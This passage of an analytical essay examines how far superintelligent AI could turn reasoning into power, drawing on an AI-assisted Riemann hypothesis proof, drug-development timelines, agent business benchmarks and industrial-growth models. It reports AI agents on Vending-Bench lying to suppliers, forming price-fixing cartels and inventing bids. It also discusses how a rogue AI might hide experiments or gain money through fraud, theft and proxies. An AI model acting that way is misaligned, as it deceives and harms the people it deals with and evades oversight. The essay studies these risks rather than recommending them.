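The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct. Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics. The Lean FRO (the nonprofit that develops Lean) and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the statement.

The communities certified that Alpöge's code proves the classical Riemann hypothesis. They gave four grounds:

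1. Experts had carefully vetted Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem in the code is exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. Several independent proof checkers had accepted the proof.

The third check matters because Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement, as it did in Meta's textbook project. Here the statement came from an earlier project, described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so Alpöge and Claude could not have worded it to make their task easier.

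Lean can have bugs, like any other software. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks proofs, and that programmers have written versions of it in several languages. A bug in one version is unlikely to appear in the others. Two of the checkers used on Alpöge's proof have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

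The code also contains a proof of a generalized hypothesis, which covers a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. The communities' statement does not cover this proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a separate log of checks on all five main theorems. A Russian news report, *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), notes that these theorems include the generalized result but not the wider classes of functions for which mathematicians expect something similar. Some of Sutherland's checks were still running on November 22, and the finished ones had found no errors.

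None of this settles whether the Clay Mathematics Institute will award its million-dollar prize for a solution. The rules require publication and at least two years of scrutiny. The institute has also not decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize for a proof that relied so heavily on Claude, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

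### What Alpöge contributed, and who understands the proof

Alpöge gave Claude substantial mathematical guidance as well as encouragement. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of his announcement. Mathematicians proved a version of the hypothesis in a simpler setting long ago, and one of their methods, due to Stepanov, relies on an ingredient called multiplicity that is hard to find among the whole numbers. Alpöge writes that he guided the work to a promising analogy with a simplified problem, and that Claude then got ahead of him. The two considered linking constructions called theta lifts, each of which would imitate a little multiplicity. Claude proposed a chain whose length grows with the range of numbers under study.

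No one knows how much of this Claude could have done alone. According to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's column on mathematics and AI, the result seems to have required Alpöge's expertise, unlike other recent AI proofs. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) can't tell how much of Alpöge's success comes from skill and how much from better models and more computing power. Sumner's attempt in August, which no specialist guided, did not produce a proof, but it came before some of the ideas that Alpöge used. A fair test would give the same model and published work to people with less expertise.

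Nobody fully understands the proof yet, a point the Fields Medal winner James Maynard has made to reporters. Alpöge says he hasn't mastered all of it, and one expert told Quanta Magazine that the Lean code was the only reason to take his outline seriously. International Business Times found that no full account for human readers had appeared in a journal by December.

AI systems have done much of the work of making the proof easier to follow. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. According to IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, Claude wrote all the new code, in places replacing the original argument with a different one, and no mathematician has read it through. Volunteers outside the company had found that automatic tools could remove only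 about 8 percent of the original code. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a 15-step explanation of the core argument by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo. His fuller account, written with the help of several AI systems, had reached 265 pages by November 22 and was still incomplete.

Many mathematicians consider this a serious shortcoming. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University as saying that mathematics is about the question "why?", which the proof does not answer. Persiflage replies that having a proof has become separate from understanding it, and that people can now start on understanding this one.

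Human understanding matters less to the question of power, because an AI system can build on a theorem that no person understands. The shorter version is good evidence that Claude could take the original argument apart and rebuild it. The lack of understanding mainly hurts those trying to keep up with the system or supervise it.

The proof also came much sooner than well-informed people expected. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* notes that Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. Skilled forecasters had given only a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another of the Clay Institute's prize problems by the end of 2026. These errors don't lower the minimum number of experiments, but they suggest that people are bad at guessing which problems require new experiments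 and which need only a better idea.

### Navier–Stokes and the question of credit

Another of the prize problems asks whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. OpenAI announced a solution to the problem on September 8, 2026, with a full Lean version. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, reports that a few hours earlier Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had described progress he had made with Alpöge. Their work built on a program begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

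According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), OpenAI took up the problem after hearing that rivals were close, and reportedly used 10,000 agents and millions of dollars. Buckmaster says OpenAI reached its answer by the route he and Alpöge had been following. Some people allege that OpenAI used unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its AI tools, which the company strongly denies. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math’s greatest riddle* (2026), the proof appeared correct to mathematicians by late November, but they had not fully vetted it. Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result of their own on the same day as the Riemann proof.

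The dispute affects how much of the result we can credit to the AI alone. In the counting example, a reasoner who is told which thousandth of the possibilities to search needs ten fewer experiments. Even if OpenAI did nothing wrong, it knew that the problem was within reach, and people had already made progress toward a solution. Its agents may have done something very difficult, but they did not have to choose the problem or find the general direction from scratch.

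OpenAI's next release, on October 6, is better evidence of breadth. It contained 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model, though Understanding AI counts 706 significant results. Many have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all the Lean proofs and checking that they were consistent, without understanding any of them. The manuscripts name no human authors. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI signs such papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author.

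OpenAI gave up part of its lead by publishing one result in this release, which a competitor then used as a starting point. Alpöge's timeline, which Mowshowitz summarizes, starts with a determinant that OpenAI announced on October 6 and ends with the generalized Riemann hypothesis on November 16, less than six weeks later.

### From proofs to laboratories

People disagree about what these results imply for other sciences. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI work at Meta, argues that the hardest intellectual problems in nearly every major field are easier than the Riemann hypothesis. Business Today quotes him as saying that the remaining hurdles are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to work for "anything you can definitely test", including AI research. Understanding AI says the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and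 programming, in which case a system could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Wang may be right that intelligence is no longer the main obstacle, but that would leave experimentation, which this premise has to account for. Yudkowsky's condition is more useful, as long as we also ask what a test costs and how long it takes. Lean users checked Alpöge's 17 million lines in about a day. Testing a new training method for AI can take months, and testing whether a drug prevents dementia can take many years.

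Existing data can make up for some of this. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, often does in minutes what once took a laboratory months or years. Its developers trained it on about 170,000 structures that biologists had worked out by experiment over half a century. In a field without such a collection, someone has to make one first.

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to *The New York Times*, a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Both accounts can be true. Claude may have noticed something the group had missed, but if so, it had the help of several years of other people's laboratory work.

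Automated laboratories are the most direct way to let AI systems gather their own data. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for a robotic laboratory to find a cheaper way to make a protein outside living cells. The robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds, and the best recipe cost 40 percent less than the previous best. This is a real improvement, but the project involved only one protein, and people still had to handle some of the chemicals. The result also depended heavily on the number of tests, which averaged about 6,000 per round. Running that many is practical only when each test needs just a drop of liquid and a few hours.

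Robots can also produce results faster than anyone can interpret them reliably. In 2023 the developers of the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days. Other chemists examined the data and concluded that it had not discovered any new materials. They thought the software had misread X-ray measurements and that many of the samples were probably known compounds. The proof checker Lean would have rejected a similar mistake in a proof, but experimental science has no such automatic check, and checking a surprising result usually means doing more experiments.

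A developer with a large lead in reasoning would therefore gain most in fields where tests are cheap or others have already collected the data. In other fields, it would still need laboratories, though it would make better use of each one than its rivals would.

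## Turning knowledge into technology

The fifth premise is that greater intelligence would also speed up the step from discoveries to usable technology. In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin found evidence that uranium atoms can split, and physicists soon realized that a bomb might be possible. The first bomb exploded in July 1945. Much of the time between was spent winning government support, building enormous plants and producing the material for the bomb. For the premise to hold, a superintelligent system would have to shorten such work as well as the physics.

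### A century of progress in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought argue that AI will probably fit a century of technological progress into less than ten years. At that pace, the first atomic bomb test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of fission.

Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. By one estimate, AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year, measured by the number of human researchers who could do the same work. Each year, the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls roughly tenfold, and the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold. The estimate is the product of these two rates.

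This growth adds little to total research effort while AI does only a small share of the research. Once AI effort matches human effort, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think likely by 2045, total effort grows mainly because AI effort does. In their cautious scenario, developers can no longer increase the size of training runs and AI systems do not speed up their own improvement, but AI effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. In their aggressive scenario, it grows 25-fold a year, or about a hundred-trillion-fold in a decade.

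To work out how much effort a century of progress needs, they use Jones's equation, which the section on AI research introduced. They set λ, the duplication penalty, at 0.75. For β, which measures how fast ideas get harder to find, they use 2.4, an estimate for the whole American economy. When research effort grows steadily, the equation implies that

growth of technology = (λ/β) × growth of research effort

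When research effort grows by 4 percent a year, technology improves by 1.25 percent a year, roughly the historical pace. To reach ten times that pace, or 12.5 percent a year, at once, effort has to jump about 21.5-fold, because 21.5 to the power 0.75 is 10. Effort then has to grow by 40 percent a year to maintain the pace, which multiplies it by another 29 over ten years, for a total increase of about 620-fold. If effort rises smoothly instead, it has to double every year, an increase of about a thousandfold over the decade.

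MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that their cautious scenario would bring more than three hundred years of progress. This argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion. The values in the calculation give returns to research effort of only about 0.3, so progress would fade if effort stopped growing, but ten years of growth would be enough.

So far the calculation treats research as pure thought. To allow for laboratories and physical work, they replace research effort with C^0.7 × P^0.3, where C is thinking and P is everything physical. The 0.7 comes from the share of American research spending that goes on labor. If P never grows, the 620-fold increase requires C to grow about 10,000-fold, which is also the allowance they settle on in the main text. Even the cautious scenario exceeds it a thousand times over. (Their text compares it with a ten-billion-fold increase, but their own table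 puts the cautious figure at ten million.)

The weak point is the formula, because it lets enough thinking make up for any shortage of laboratories. Economists call this an elasticity of substitution of 1. If the elasticity is below 1, there is a limit to how much extra thinking alone can raise research effort. With the same 70–30 split and unchanged laboratories, unlimited thinking could raise it only about 3.3-fold at an elasticity of 0.5, and 1.5-fold at 0.25. Making a century of progress in a decade would then also require laboratories with a few hundred times today's capacity.

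In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse report another test, which Trammell suggested. It assumes that researchers do the easily divided tasks first, so each further increase in the number of researchers helps less. Ten million times the effort then raises the growth of technology from 1.5 to 19.6 percent a year, about thirteenfold. That is barely enough for their case, and the calculation leaves out the fact that ideas get harder to find. They concede that on this model their case "no longer seems clear".

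They reply that AI systems could plan each experiment more carefully than any human team could manage, reuse old data, and replace some experiments with simulations, for instance in materials science. Investors would also have strong reasons to build more laboratories. Finally, they argue that because progress is an average over many fields, a century's worth could come from mathematics, computer science and computational biology even if medicine made no progress. This last reply is fair as a claim about how much the world learns, but it is less helpful on the question of power, because progress in algebra can't replace a specific technology that a government wants, such as missile defense.

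### Amdahl's law and the time a drug takes

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. Engineers now express this as Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on work that can be sped up, and s is how many times faster that work goes. Suppose 90 percent of a project runs a hundred times faster and the rest can't be sped up. The faster part now takes 0.9 percent of the original time and the rest still takes 10 percent, so the whole project takes 10.9 percent of the original time and finishes about nine times faster.

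| Speed of the part that can go faster | If that part is 50% of the project | If it is 90% | If it is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 9.9 | 91 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 10 | 100 |

Fixed steps also shrink the leader's advantage. In the middle column, a company whose AI works a hundred times as fast as people finishes projects 9.2 times faster than before. A rival whose AI works ten times as fast as people finishes them 5.3 times faster. The leader therefore finishes projects less than twice as fast as the rival, even though its AI works ten times as fast.

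Faster research would shorten only part of drug development. In 2010 Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly estimated how long each stage usually takes. Finding and refining a promising compound took 4.5 years, laboratory and animal safety tests one year, human trials 6.5 years, and approval and launch 1.5 years, for a total of 13.5 years. If AI did the first 4.5 years of work a hundred times faster, that stage would take 16 days, but the whole process would still take about nine years, making it only 1.5 times as fast.

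The Covid-19 vaccines show that faster design can save very little time, and that people can greatly shorten the other stages of development. In January 2020, Moderna and American government scientists settled on a vaccine design two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorized the vaccine eleven months later, so instant design would have saved only two days. Eleven months was far below the usual time because companies overlapped the stages of their trials and began manufacturing before they had the results. Some of the remaining delay was procedural. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a key meeting on Pfizer's vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator had to give the public 15 days' notice.

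Covid's rapid spread also helped. Within months, enough unvaccinated volunteers had caught it to show that the vaccines worked. A trial of a drug against a slow disease takes longer because researchers have to wait for the disease to progress.

Greater intelligence could shorten some of that waiting. Doubling a drug's effect cuts the number of patients a trial needs by about three quarters. Researchers can also measure something that changes sooner than health does. Trials of HIV drugs, for example, measure the amount of virus in patients' blood, which an effective drug reduces within weeks. But researchers first have to establish that the early measure predicts the later outcome. In the 1980s doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, assuming that this would save lives, until a large trial found that two of the drugs increased deaths. Researchers would likewise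 have to confirm that a simulated patient predicts what happens in real ones.

Better predictions would also mean fewer failed trials. According to Paul and colleagues' figures, only about 12 percent of the drugs that enter human trials reach the market. If nearly all of them succeeded, about eight times as many would reach the market, though no single drug would get there sooner.

Amdahl's law describes how long one project takes, but a rich developer could run many projects at once. With enough patients and hospitals, it could test a thousand drugs in parallel and release them all nine years later. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly write that fixed delays of a few years would postpone the fast decade without cancelling it. The postponement may not matter much for humanity as a whole, but it does matter in a contest for power, because rivals can use those years to catch up.

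### What happened when writing code became cheap

Software is the best place to observe this effect today, because AI has sped up one stage of the work much more than the others. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers in the same week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task.

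| Measure of output | Estimated level after adopting all three kinds of tool (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues think people hold up the later stages, because someone still has to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort at 0.25. That figure comes from programmers, not laboratories, so it can't be used directly in MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation, but it does show that an elasticity far below 1 is realistic.

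They then looked for effects on users in four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months, estimated from downloads or ratings, had not risen in any of the four. More of the new apps failed to find even a modest audience. Many may be poor, or users may need more time to find the good ones; the data are consistent with either explanation.

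Releases are an imperfect measure too, because one release can contain more improvements than another. The study also misses software that companies write for their own use. The bottleneck has eased with each generation of tools. Autocomplete alone raised releases by about 10 percent, a third of the effect of all three kinds of tool together.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double their output within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are changes accepted into its code. These rose from 21 a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, but the cautious estimate is that AI itself accounted for an increase of only 46 percent. Most companies may see a smaller gain, because this one did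 not limit spending on AI tools.

The company's reviewers couldn't keep up. Total pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 percent. Automated reviewers took over much of the work, and their coverage rose from about 19 to 84 percent. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later had to undo, though this measure would not reveal hidden defects or code that becomes harder to maintain.

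The human bottleneck was therefore partly a choice, because a company can remove it by trusting AI to check AI, though it will only learn later whether that trust was justified. The same study found that adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in projects begun since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. People may therefore gain more from AI when they can build something new than when they have to fit it into what they already have.

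### Invention, application and adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think delays like these will keep AI's effects gradual. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they separate three steps that people often treat as one. Invention produces new AI methods, such as language models. Innovation turns the methods into products and applications. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use them. As more people adopt a technology, it spreads through society, which they call diffusion. Each step has its own limits on how fast it can happen, so a sudden advance in methods doesn't necessarily cause a sudden change in the economy.

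Safety concerns often delay the use of new inventions. In a few hours of playing against itself, Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any person. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but they took more than two decades because developers could safely increase their driving only gradually. Tests before release can also mislead. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool had seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly predicted what doctors already knew.

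Adoption is slow because people have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. The large gains came only after owners redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Much of the knowledge in an organization is also unwritten, so an AI system would have to learn it on site, one organization at a time.

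In a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI can't remove such limits by improving its own design, because the limits lie outside it. They expect AI's economic effects to take decades even if its abilities improve very quickly. This forecast is plausible for hospitals and car makers. But a government that uses its new technology itself, or an AI system that ignores the law, doesn't need customers or a regulator's approval, so the argument about strategic advantage has to consider those cases too.

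Such an actor escapes some of the limits completely, because it doesn't have to persuade shoppers, defend itself against lawsuits or negotiate with a workforce, and it can build new factories rather than convert old ones. But its technology still has to work, so it would need to run tests even without the kind of regulator that makes companies test drugs to protect patients. Armies test missiles because a missile that fails is useless. Armies also have to learn to use their weapons. In 1940 France had about as many tanks as Germany, many of them better armored, but it lost within six weeks to a German army that had learned to use tanks together in large formations, with radios and air support. A robot army might need much less training, if its software worked in conditions that nobody had been able to rehearse.

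The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had no customers and almost no outside regulation, but it still needed about three years after the American army took charge in 1942. More than 80 percent of its money went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced uranium and plutonium, and about 4 percent went to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs. Faster thinking at Los Alamos would have saved little time if the plants had taken just as long.

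But better thinking might have changed what the Manhattan Project built. Its leaders pursued several ways of separating uranium at once because nobody knew which would work. They dropped the gas centrifuge, which later became the standard method and uses a small fraction of the electricity. A superintelligent adviser might have chosen it from the start, though engineers would still have had to make it reliable. The scientists were also so confident in the theory behind the simple uranium bomb that they never set off a complete one before the attack on Hiroshima. They did test the plutonium bomb, which was much harder to get right.

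An AI system acting alone would have fewer rules to follow than the Manhattan Project, but much less freedom to act. An army protected the project, which could take over land for its plants and tests. An AI system that had to hide its work would have to run its tests where nobody would notice them.

### Atomically precise manufacturing

Atomically precise manufacturing, a proposed technology for building objects by putting molecules exactly where a design requires them, would remove many of these delays. The engineer K. Eric Drexler first outlined the idea in 1981, made it famous in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out much of the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992). MacAskill and Moorhouse include nanotechnology, the broader field of engineering at this scale, among the destructive technologies that a fast decade might bring.

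In Drexler's design, tiny mechanical arms in a vacuum press reactive molecules against an object so that the molecules bond at a chosen spot. He called such machines assemblers, and in principle they could build more assemblers. In *Engines of Creation* he imagined one that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. With enough material and energy, there would be more than 68 billion after ten hours.

A system that had molecular machines would hardly need existing factories. In 2008, Yudkowsky described a way to get them, in which an AI designs proteins, has commercial laboratories make them, and uses the proteins to build its first molecular machines. If this worked, a clever system with an internet connection and some money could go from design to industrial production in weeks.

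Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in 2001 that assemblers were impossible for two reasons. The first was that a chemical reaction involves many neighboring atoms, and controlling them all would take more mechanical fingers than can fit in the space ("fat fingers"). The second was that an atom would often stick to the finger holding it and not come off ("sticky fingers").

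Drexler replied that his machines would have no such fingers. They would hold whole molecules and position them to react, much as enzymes do. He also pointed to ribosomes, the structures in living cells that build proteins by joining small molecules in a set order. In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry, but objected that these work in water and can't make steel or silicon chips. Smalley died in 2005, and the two never settled the harder question of whether precise assembly would work without water and with hard materials.

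In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed Drexler's calculations. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict what such systems could make, how fast they would work or how many errors they would make, and it recommended experiments.

Experimenters have since done several of the simpler things the idea requires. In 2003, researchers in Japan used the tip of a microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back, using only mechanical force. In 2012, an Australian team built a transistor around one phosphorus atom placed in silicon with near-atomic precision. A year later, chemists in Manchester made an artificial molecule that joins amino acids in a set order, as a ribosome does, but it takes hours to add each one, while a ribosome adds many every second. These results show that the sticky-fingers problem isn't universal, but the methods are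 very slow and each handles only a few kinds of atom or molecule. As far as published work shows, nobody has used Drexler's method to build even a small block of diamond, let alone a machine that can copy itself.

Progress has been much faster with proteins, which Drexler's 1981 paper proposed as the starting point. Biologists can now use AI to design proteins that don't exist in nature, order the genes for them and test the results within weeks. Drexler titled a 2024 essay *AI Has Unblocked Progress toward Generative Nanotechnologies*. But proteins are soft, most of them work in water, and nobody has shown how to get from them to machines that build with hard materials in a vacuum.

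Superintelligence might help more with developing molecular assemblers than with drug trials. A few hundred atoms in a vacuum are far easier to simulate than a human body, and a system can simulate a reaction without waiting for patients to fall ill. But the first precise machines would have to be built with much cruder ones, probably through many generations of tools, each with faults that only an experiment would reveal. Nobody knows how many generations that would take or how much simulation could shorten the process. Until that is known, any plan for world domination that depends on assemblers relies on a guess about chemistry. A system without assemblers would have to get its factories, metals and energy by ordinary means.

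## Acquiring money, machines and energy

An AI system could gain resources by taking a larger share of what already exists, through trade, investment, fraud or theft. It could also increase its own production faster than everyone else. The sixth premise, that greater intelligence would help a system gain resources faster, is probably true of both routes, but the first route runs into limits much sooner.

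### What AI agents have earned so far

The best-known test of whether AI agents can make money is Andon Labs' Vending-Bench. In its second version, an agent gets $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine business. It must find suppliers, negotiate, set prices, manage stock and pay daily fees. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, some deliveries never arrive, and some customers demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The score is the money left at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. TechFeed reports that a single run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and up to 100 million tokens, so an agent that loses track of its plans does badly.

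In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 ended the test with an average of just over $8,000, compared with just under $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. By July, Claude Opus 5 had raised the record to $11,182. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, nearly six times as much, though this figure does not come from people taking the test.

Some agents also cheated. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper competing offer and planned to make a rival depend on it for stock. In the company's other business simulations, the same model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier models but did worse on the test. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports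 that Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. In a real business, some of this behavior would bring lawsuits or drive customers away, so the scores may overstate what these agents could earn.

Competition also lowers profits. When several agents sold at the same location in July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the most, about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000. The Chinese model Kimi K3 made about $3,200.

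Real shops have been harder for AI agents to run than simulated ones. In mid-2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs began Project Vend, in which Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to IntuitionLabs, the shop lost money at first, partly because staff had talked Claude into giving discounts. Claude also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. Later that year, journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* persuaded an improved version to give away its stock, including a PlayStation 5. By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven real vending machines with total sales of a little over $14,000, before costs, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

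Trading tests are harder to interpret because luck matters more. In late 2025, the company Nof1 gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for about two weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22 percent and one other model made a small profit, while the other four lost between roughly 30 and 60 percent. Two weeks of risky bets by one copy of each model can't show which models trade well.

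### Why a good trader stops growing

A much more intelligent system would presumably trade better than these models, but no trader can keep multiplying a fortune at the same rate. Anyone who buys a large amount of something pushes up its price, and selling pushes the price back down. A common rule of thumb is that

price change ≈ σ × √(Q/V)

Here σ is the price's normal daily move, Q is the size of the trade and V is the total value traded that day. Suppose a share normally moves 2 percent a day, $100 million of it is traded daily, and an AI system knows that it is underpriced by 1 percent.

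| Amount the system buys | Cost of moving the price | Profit if the system is right |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.2% | $8,000 |
| $11 million | 0.67% | $37,000 |
| $25 million | 1% | Nothing |

With $11 million the system has earned nearly all it can from this discovery, and a thousand times as much money would not help. Better predictions could increase its profit much more. If it found a share that was 2 percent too cheap, its best possible profit would be eight times as large. The returns to intelligence in trading can therefore be high even though the returns to money fall quickly. But large mispricings are rare, and become rarer as clever traders correct them.

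The most successful fund on record, the Medallion fund, shows the limit in practice. It is run by Renaissance Technologies, a firm of mathematicians and physicists, and earned about 66 percent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, according to Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 book about the firm's founder. At that rate, $10 billion would grow to about $250 trillion in twenty years. But the firm has kept the fund at roughly $10 billion and paid out the profits, because its methods don't work with much more money.

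An ordinary business can grow larger than a trading fund because it creates something new to sell. It still has to win customers, and when it lends or invests its profits, it depends on other people to build things with the money.

### Owning things without legal standing

An AI system acting alone would have further trouble because no country's law treats it as a person. It can't own a building, sign a contract in its own name or sue someone who cheats it. Banks have to check their customers' identities, and chip makers, landlords and power companies also want to know who is paying.

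Software can spend cryptocurrency if it has the right secret key, just as a person can. A system could also get a person to open accounts for it, through payment or deception. In 2014 the legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued that American law might even let software control a company with no human members, though courts have not settled the question. These arrangements are fragile because the person holding the accounts might take the money, and a court could freeze the company's assets once someone discovered that software controlled it.

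A system that stole money would not need customers, but it would still have to launder the money and find someone to sell, house and power its chips. In February 2025, hackers working for North Korea stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, the largest theft of its kind. If a server with eight AI chips and its share of a data center costs about $425,000, that would pay for some 28,000 chips, less than 3 percent of the number Epoch AI estimated OpenAI had in 2025. Stealing a much larger sum would help less than it seems, because banks can reverse transfers and governments can cancel money that exists only as a ledger entry.

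A company or government that directs the system avoids most of these barriers. The main limit on how much it can take is then the size of the world economy, and to grow further it must make things.

### Machines that build machines

If a factory owner doubles the number of machines but can't find more machinists, half the machines will sit idle. This is a large part of why rich economies grow slowly. They can make more equipment but not more workers, so they consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Robots controlled by sufficiently capable AI would remove this limit. Factories could then build robots, the robots could build more factories, and this loop could make output grow much faster, which is called an "industrial explosion".

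*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) calculates how fast the loop could run. Damon Binder, a physicist by training, works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. He starts with American government tables of what about 400 industries buy from each other. A steelworks, for example, needs ore, coal, electricity and machinery. He adds the buildings and equipment that each industry uses and how quickly they wear out, then replaces human workers with robots and data centers. Finally, he uses a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to find which mix of industries can copy itself fastest, and how fast that is.

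Robots are a small part of the cost. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) allows for construction time and for mines becoming less productive. It finds a maximum growth rate of 0.59 a year when factories run as they would in a national emergency, which gives a doubling time of ln 2 / 0.59, or about 1.2 years.

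| Use of output | Doubling time at emergency production | Doubling time if factories never stop |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes into more production | 1.2 years | 9 months |
| People consume part of it | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

These figures may understate the speed of growth because they assume no new technology beyond the AI and robots. They may also overstate it, because they describe an economy that has already shifted production from restaurant meals and clothing to steel, machine tools and robots. Binder expects that shift to take years. He estimates that electricity output would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. The number of robots would grow from almost none to tens of millions within a few years.

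*The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 essay by Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought, reaches a similar figure with a different argument. It describes three stages. First, AI systems direct human workers moment by moment, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and the robot factories copy themselves about once a year. Finally, nanotechnology might cut that doubling time to days or weeks.

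The last stage relies partly on a comparison with living things, some of which double in hours, and requires solving the same chemistry problems as Drexler's assemblers. The first stage is also uncertain because it depends on how much better the best workers are than average ones. David Manheim argued that the essay underestimates the effect by assuming that skill follows a bell curve, when a few workers may be many times better than the rest.

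### Electricity, materials and land

Every new power plant takes energy to build, which limits how fast a self-copying economy can grow. If a solar farm needs 1.6 years to generate the energy used to build it, an economy powered by such farms can't grow faster than about 1/1.6, or 0.64 a year. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* gives this figure for today's solar technology and puts the growth rate of a whole economy powered this way at 0.48 a year, doubling every 17 months.

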